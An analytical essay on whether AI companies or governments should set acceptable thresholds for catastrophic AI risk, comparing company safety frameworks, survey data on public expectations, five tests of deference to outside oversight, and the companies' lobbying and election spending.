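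A company with a finished model has to release it or hold it back, and either choice requires some view of how much danger is too much. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, leaves the matter entirely to the state. According to the Future of Life Institute's index, it has published no safety framework and relies on government guidance, an approach to highly advanced AI that the institute calls "complete passivity". Z.ai's framework grade was D-, below that of every American company in the index. The Chinese incident rules that the institute describes mainly cover unlawful or synthetic content, so a developer could follow them faithfully and still have no plan for a model that helps people make pathogens.

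Outsiders who set a threshold also have to choose it somewhat arbitrarily. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), which proposes grading the companies' policies from A to F, defines a catastrophe as 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in costs, a definition it calls "somewhat arbitrary". That is five times as many people as the lowest reading of OpenAI's definition, but half as much money. OpenAI had no generally accepted figure to adopt in 2024, and according to the rubric, each developer set its own acceptable level of risk because no universal standard existed.

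Once a company has published a threshold, other people can criticise it or build on it. The rubric gives three reasons for grading frameworks: critics can find the flaws, companies may compete for better grades, and regulators can practise judging frameworks before a law requires it. Some of this has happened. California, New York and the EU have all built their rules around safety frameworks, which companies tried out first.

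The companies have mostly taken numbers from legislators rather than supplying them. OpenAI's legal document takes its thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion from California law, and Anthropic's draft bill uses almost the same figures. OpenAI's own threshold of thousands of deaths doesn't appear in any of these laws. So the companies have given legislators a useful template, but less help with the value judgment that the companies say isn't theirs to make.

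Samadi (2026), in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, offers a different defence. He accepts that somebody always has to use judgement, and argues that the documents let others review it. If a framework names the chief executive as the person who accepts the remaining risk, then a director, a judge or a journalist knows whom to question. This is an advantage of OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks, but it applies less to Google DeepMind's. Stelling and colleagues point out that earlier versions of that framework named three councils, which version 3.0 replaced with an "appropriate governance function".

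Stelling and colleagues are fairly tolerant of vague promises, because a company that is still learning to manage a new kind of risk needs room to change its methods, and rigid commitments can distort its assessments. They think the current frameworks are more useful for that learning than for outsiders who want to hold a company to its commitments.

A company that calls its threshold provisional is also being more modest than one that says it knows what society wants, and it gives legislators no reason to treat the threshold as settled. But this modesty counts in the company's favour only if it would give up the decision to someone with a better claim to make it.

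### Why a company's line may be wrong for everyone else

Norway's petroleum regulations require each operator to write its own risk acceptance criteria for major accidents and environmental harm. Abrahamsen and Aven (2012), in *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities*, argue that if an industry is to use such criteria at all, the authorities should write them, because the limits companies choose for themselves will not usually be the best ones for society.

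They base this on expected utility theory, which ranks choices by the average value of their possible outcomes, weighted by probability. An invented example shows how a company and society can disagree without either making a mistake. Suppose a developer expects to earn $10 billion from a model, and the most it can lose in a disaster is its own value, $500 billion. Its expected gain exceeds its expected loss as long as the chance of disaster is below 10/500, or 2 per cent.

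Suppose that the model is worth $50 billion to society as a whole, including the developer, and that the disaster would cost society $10 trillion. Society gains on average only if the chance of disaster is below 0.5 per cent ($50 billion divided by $10 trillion). At 1 per cent, on average, the developer gains $5 billion and society loses $50 billion.

In general the limit is *B*/*L*, the benefit divided by the possible loss, and the developer's *B* and *L* differ from society's. The developer could also be too cautious. If the model led to medicines worth $400 billion to other people, society could accept a 4 per cent chance, and a developer that thought only of its own finances would hold the model back. (All this counts a dollar lost in a catastrophe as no worse than any other dollar. If people would pay extra to avoid the very worst outcomes, society's limit is lower.)

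The argument assumes that the company gives most weight to its own gains and losses, which doesn't require anyone there to be greedy or dishonest. Anthropic would reply that it set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust to prevent that. The Trust may well bring the company's limit closer to society's, but nobody outside the company can tell how close, because Anthropic doesn't publish the limit.

Some of the choices are about fairness, and adding up costs and benefits can't settle them. Koessler and colleagues note that oil and gas facilities in the United States must meet stricter risk thresholds near schools, hospitals or prisons. Someone decided that children, patients and prisoners should have more protection than other people. An AI company has no obvious authority to make such a decision for people who have never used its products.

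#### Can governments do better?

Governments have their own faults. The NRC took almost six years to settle its nuclear safety goals. The Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026 without publishing the level of risk it objected to. A regulator can also come to depend on the industry it oversees, as the FAA depended on Boeing's engineers.

These faults don't all support leaving the decision to companies. Slowness is a good reason for companies to set provisional thresholds. Arbitrary orders are a reason to make officials publish their criteria and defend them in court, a check that a company's own rulings lack. Regulatory capture is a serious worry, but it is awkward for an industry to raise it while spending heavily to influence who writes the rules.

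Pistillo suggests a compromise in which standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, write a common list of the simpler abilities that a model needs before it can do something dangerous. Companies would then refer to that list in their policies, and the Frontier Model Forum could help developers agree on it early. This would stop each company from inventing its own measure and make their models easier to compare. But the list would not settle how much risk to accept, and people from industry would help write it.

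### What the public might accept

Hardly anyone has asked the public how much AI risk is acceptable. One attempt, the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence, questioned 933 Australians in 2025. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) reports that 94 per cent expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. The risk of dying on a commercial flight is about one in 30 million, and about 150 people die on such flights each year.

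The university adds that experts put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher than the risk from flying, and that AI experts put it 30,000 times higher. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, compares the lower figure to five Dreamliners crashing every day. The comparison is about right, since 4,000 times 150 deaths a year is 600,000, or roughly 330 for each aircraft. These figures are averages, and most of the deaths presumably come from disasters that will probably not happen in any given year.

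Whether a forecast counts as tolerable depends heavily on the choice of aviation as the benchmark. Spread over 8 billion people, 600,000 deaths a year is a risk of about 0.75 in 10,000 for each person. That is just under the limit of one in 10,000 that Britain's Health and Safety Executive sets for members of the public, though 75 times the level it considers broadly acceptable. The AI experts' figure would be well over the limit. So a forecast of 600,000 deaths a year could be intolerable by aviation's standards but barely tolerable by those of a British chemical plant.

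A company could turn the Australians' answer into a risk threshold. If AI may cause an average of 150 deaths a year, a pandemic that killed a million people could happen no more than once every 6,700 years or so. If five developers shared that allowance equally, each could cause no more than one such pandemic every 33,000 years or so. But the same allowance would permit an attack that killed 2,000 people about every 13 years, which many of the 94 per cent would surely reject. People care about whether an attack is deliberate and how large a disaster is, but a threshold based on average deaths gives no extra weight to either.

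The result is also weaker evidence than it looks. Respondents said they expect AI to be as safe as flying, but they did not name the most risk they would accept in return for new medicines or cheaper services. As in the American survey of 1978, they could ask for more safety without giving anything up. A better exercise would tell people the likely benefits and the range of expert estimates, give them time to argue, and then ask them to choose between limits.

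No company appears to have used this survey, or any other, to set a threshold for catastrophic risk. Three companies have consulted the public about how chatbots should behave. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a model, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out democratic methods, and Meta ran a forum on generative AI with Stanford University. The companies therefore know how to consult people, but none of the three asked participants what probability of disaster would be acceptable.

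### Five tests of deference

A company's conduct can show whether it would give up the choice, even before anyone offers to take it over. Five kinds of conduct would be good evidence that it means what it says:

1. it adopts an outside definition of severe harm where one exists;
2. it states the probability of severe harm that it tolerates, so that others can object;
3. it gives an outsider the power to veto a release;
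4. it needs an outsider's consent before it loosens a threshold;
5. it supports laws that would bind it.

The table applies these tests to four companies as of early December 2026.

| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside definition | partly: California's figures in its legal document, its own in the Preparedness Framework | no: its main policy declines statutory definitions and leaves them to compliance documents | no: its framework leaves "severe" undefined | no: its framework uses its own wording |
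| Tolerated probability | no: safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk | no: it reports on risk but sets no maximum | no: it refers to "expected harm" without a figure | no: it gives example test scores instead |
| Outside veto | no: a board committee can reverse a decision, but assessors can only publish | partly: the Trust must approve a release that relies heavily on marginal risk | no: its framework names no outside body with a veto | no: even the board has no stated power over deployment |
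| Outside consent to loosen | no: the chief executive decides unless the board reverses it | no: the board approves changes after consulting the Trust | no: internal governance bodies review changes | none known: it replaced its main test in April 2026 |
| Support for binding laws | mixed: opposed California's SB 1047, endorsed Illinois's SB 315 | mostly yes: endorsed SB 53 and SB 315, drafted a federal bill | mostly no: opposed SB 1047, though its chief executive backed Amodei's September plan | no: lobbied against SB 1047 and declined to sign the EU's code |

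All four companies fail the second test, which is the easiest to pass. A company could publish a provisional figure now without delaying a model or falling behind a rival. It might fear that California's attorney general or a victim's lawyer would later use the figure against it. Fear of being held to account is understandable, but it is hard to reconcile with wanting others to judge.

An outside veto is a more demanding test. A company that let an outsider block its releases might fall behind competitors that didn't, so a company that says it will accept a veto once its rivals do may be sincere. Competition is a weaker excuse for failing the fourth test. OpenAI or Anthropic could keep its present thresholds, tighten them whenever it liked, and ask an independent body only before loosening one. It would lose some flexibility if a threshold turned out to be badly drawn.

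The first test needs care because California's law applies to these companies whatever their own policies say. Anthropic has a reasonable case for focusing its main policy on harms much larger than 50 deaths. But a company that thought legislators had more right to decide could treat their figure as a minimum and add stricter rules for larger disasters.

It would be unfair to hold every company equally to every test, because they have promised different things. Anthropic has mainly asked for third parties to judge whether a model is safe enough, so the veto and the support for laws are the best measures of its sincerity, and it does better on these than the others. OpenAI has said that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, so it has less excuse for keeping its own definition of severe harm and naming no probability. Google DeepMind and Meta have promised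 less, beyond the Frontier Model Forum's call for a discussion, and should be held to less.

### What the companies lobbied for

Supporting a law that would bind all developers doesn't put a company at a disadvantage, so the collective-action problem doesn't excuse failing the fifth test and is, if anything, a reason to pass it. The Future of Life Institute compiled the companies' positions from evidence up to 3 June 2026, and most of the next table comes from its record. For Google DeepMind, the record often relies on the positions of Google or of trade groups Google belongs to.

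| Law or proposal | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2022–23 | lobbied to weaken parts of it | none recorded | opposed a "high-risk" label for general-purpose models | lobbied to limit its safety rules |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | opposed | raised concerns, then gave cautious support | opposed | lobbied against |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | no public stance | endorsed | a trade group opposed it | no public stance |
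| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | none recorded | none recorded | trade groups opposed it | opposed through affiliated groups |
| Federal law to override state AI laws | supported in 2025 | opposed in 2025; now wants a federal minimum | called for federal leadership | supported in 2025 |
| Illinois's SB 315, 2026 | endorsed | endorsed | a trade group opposed it | a trade group opposed it |

A trade group's position is weaker evidence than a company's own. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which opposed the Illinois bill, has many members, and Google or Meta may have disagreed with its position. Either could have endorsed the bill publicly, as OpenAI and Anthropic did.

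SB 1047, the first serious American test of this deference, would have imposed safety requirements on the developers of the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Google and Meta had argued that it would stifle innovation. OpenAI made a similar objection to requirements such as third-party evaluations and incident reporting, and said they would put American firms at a disadvantage. By late 2026, OpenAI had invited outside assessors onto its premises and was calling for common standards on incident reporting. It may have changed its mind about what is practical, and it may also prefer to accept such measures on terms it can negotiate and later withdraw.

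Sam Altman's position has moved back and forth. In 2023 he urged senators to introduce federal licensing and external audits. Two years later he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. In the autumn of 2026 he asked for limits on superintelligence and backed Amodei's plan, under which governments would help set the pace of development.

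OpenAI can partly answer the charge of inconsistency. In 2023 it called for democratic control only of AI far beyond the systems of the time, so it could oppose strict rules for GPT-4 and still want them for superintelligence. That answer has weakened as models have become more capable. In September 2026 OpenAI declared Astra a critical cyber risk, the highest danger level on its own scale, so it can't easily argue that public control can wait.

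Anthropic's record is the most consistent with what it says, though not completely so. It endorsed SB 53 before the governor signed it, but said in doing so that federal rules would be better than a patchwork of state ones. Earlier that year, it had opposed federal efforts to override state laws. Amodei's November 2026 proposal, which would let states go further than federal law in most areas, is closer to that earlier position.

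#### Money in elections

In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports rules for AI and planned to back 30 to 50 candidates from both parties. The donation fits Anthropic's public position, but it also means that Anthropic is helping to choose the people it says should govern it.

Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, argues that some large companies exaggerate existential risk to win rules that lock out smaller competitors. That could be true of expensive licensing requirements, but it doesn't describe SB 53 well, because the law places its heaviest requirements on large companies like Anthropic.

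Meta started political committees of its own in 2025 to support state candidates who favour a lighter approach to AI.

The largest sums in the institute's record are those of Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, founded with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It had raised more than $125 million since mid-2025, over six times Anthropic's donation, and had spent almost $16 million by May 2026 on candidates from both parties who support a national framework for AI. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, says the company doesn't directly fund any super PACs, the committees that can spend unlimited amounts on American elections, so Brockman's role is evidence more about him than about the company.

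Leading the Future aims to fight "burdensome regulation", and it counts safety testing before release and liability requirements as examples. Yet on 30 November Brockman and Altman wrote that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before going beyond each capability threshold. The two positions are compatible if developers agree on the thresholds among themselves and no regulator enforces them. If Congress wrote the same principle into law and required tests before release, the group Brockman helped to found would have reason to oppose the law, given its stated aims.
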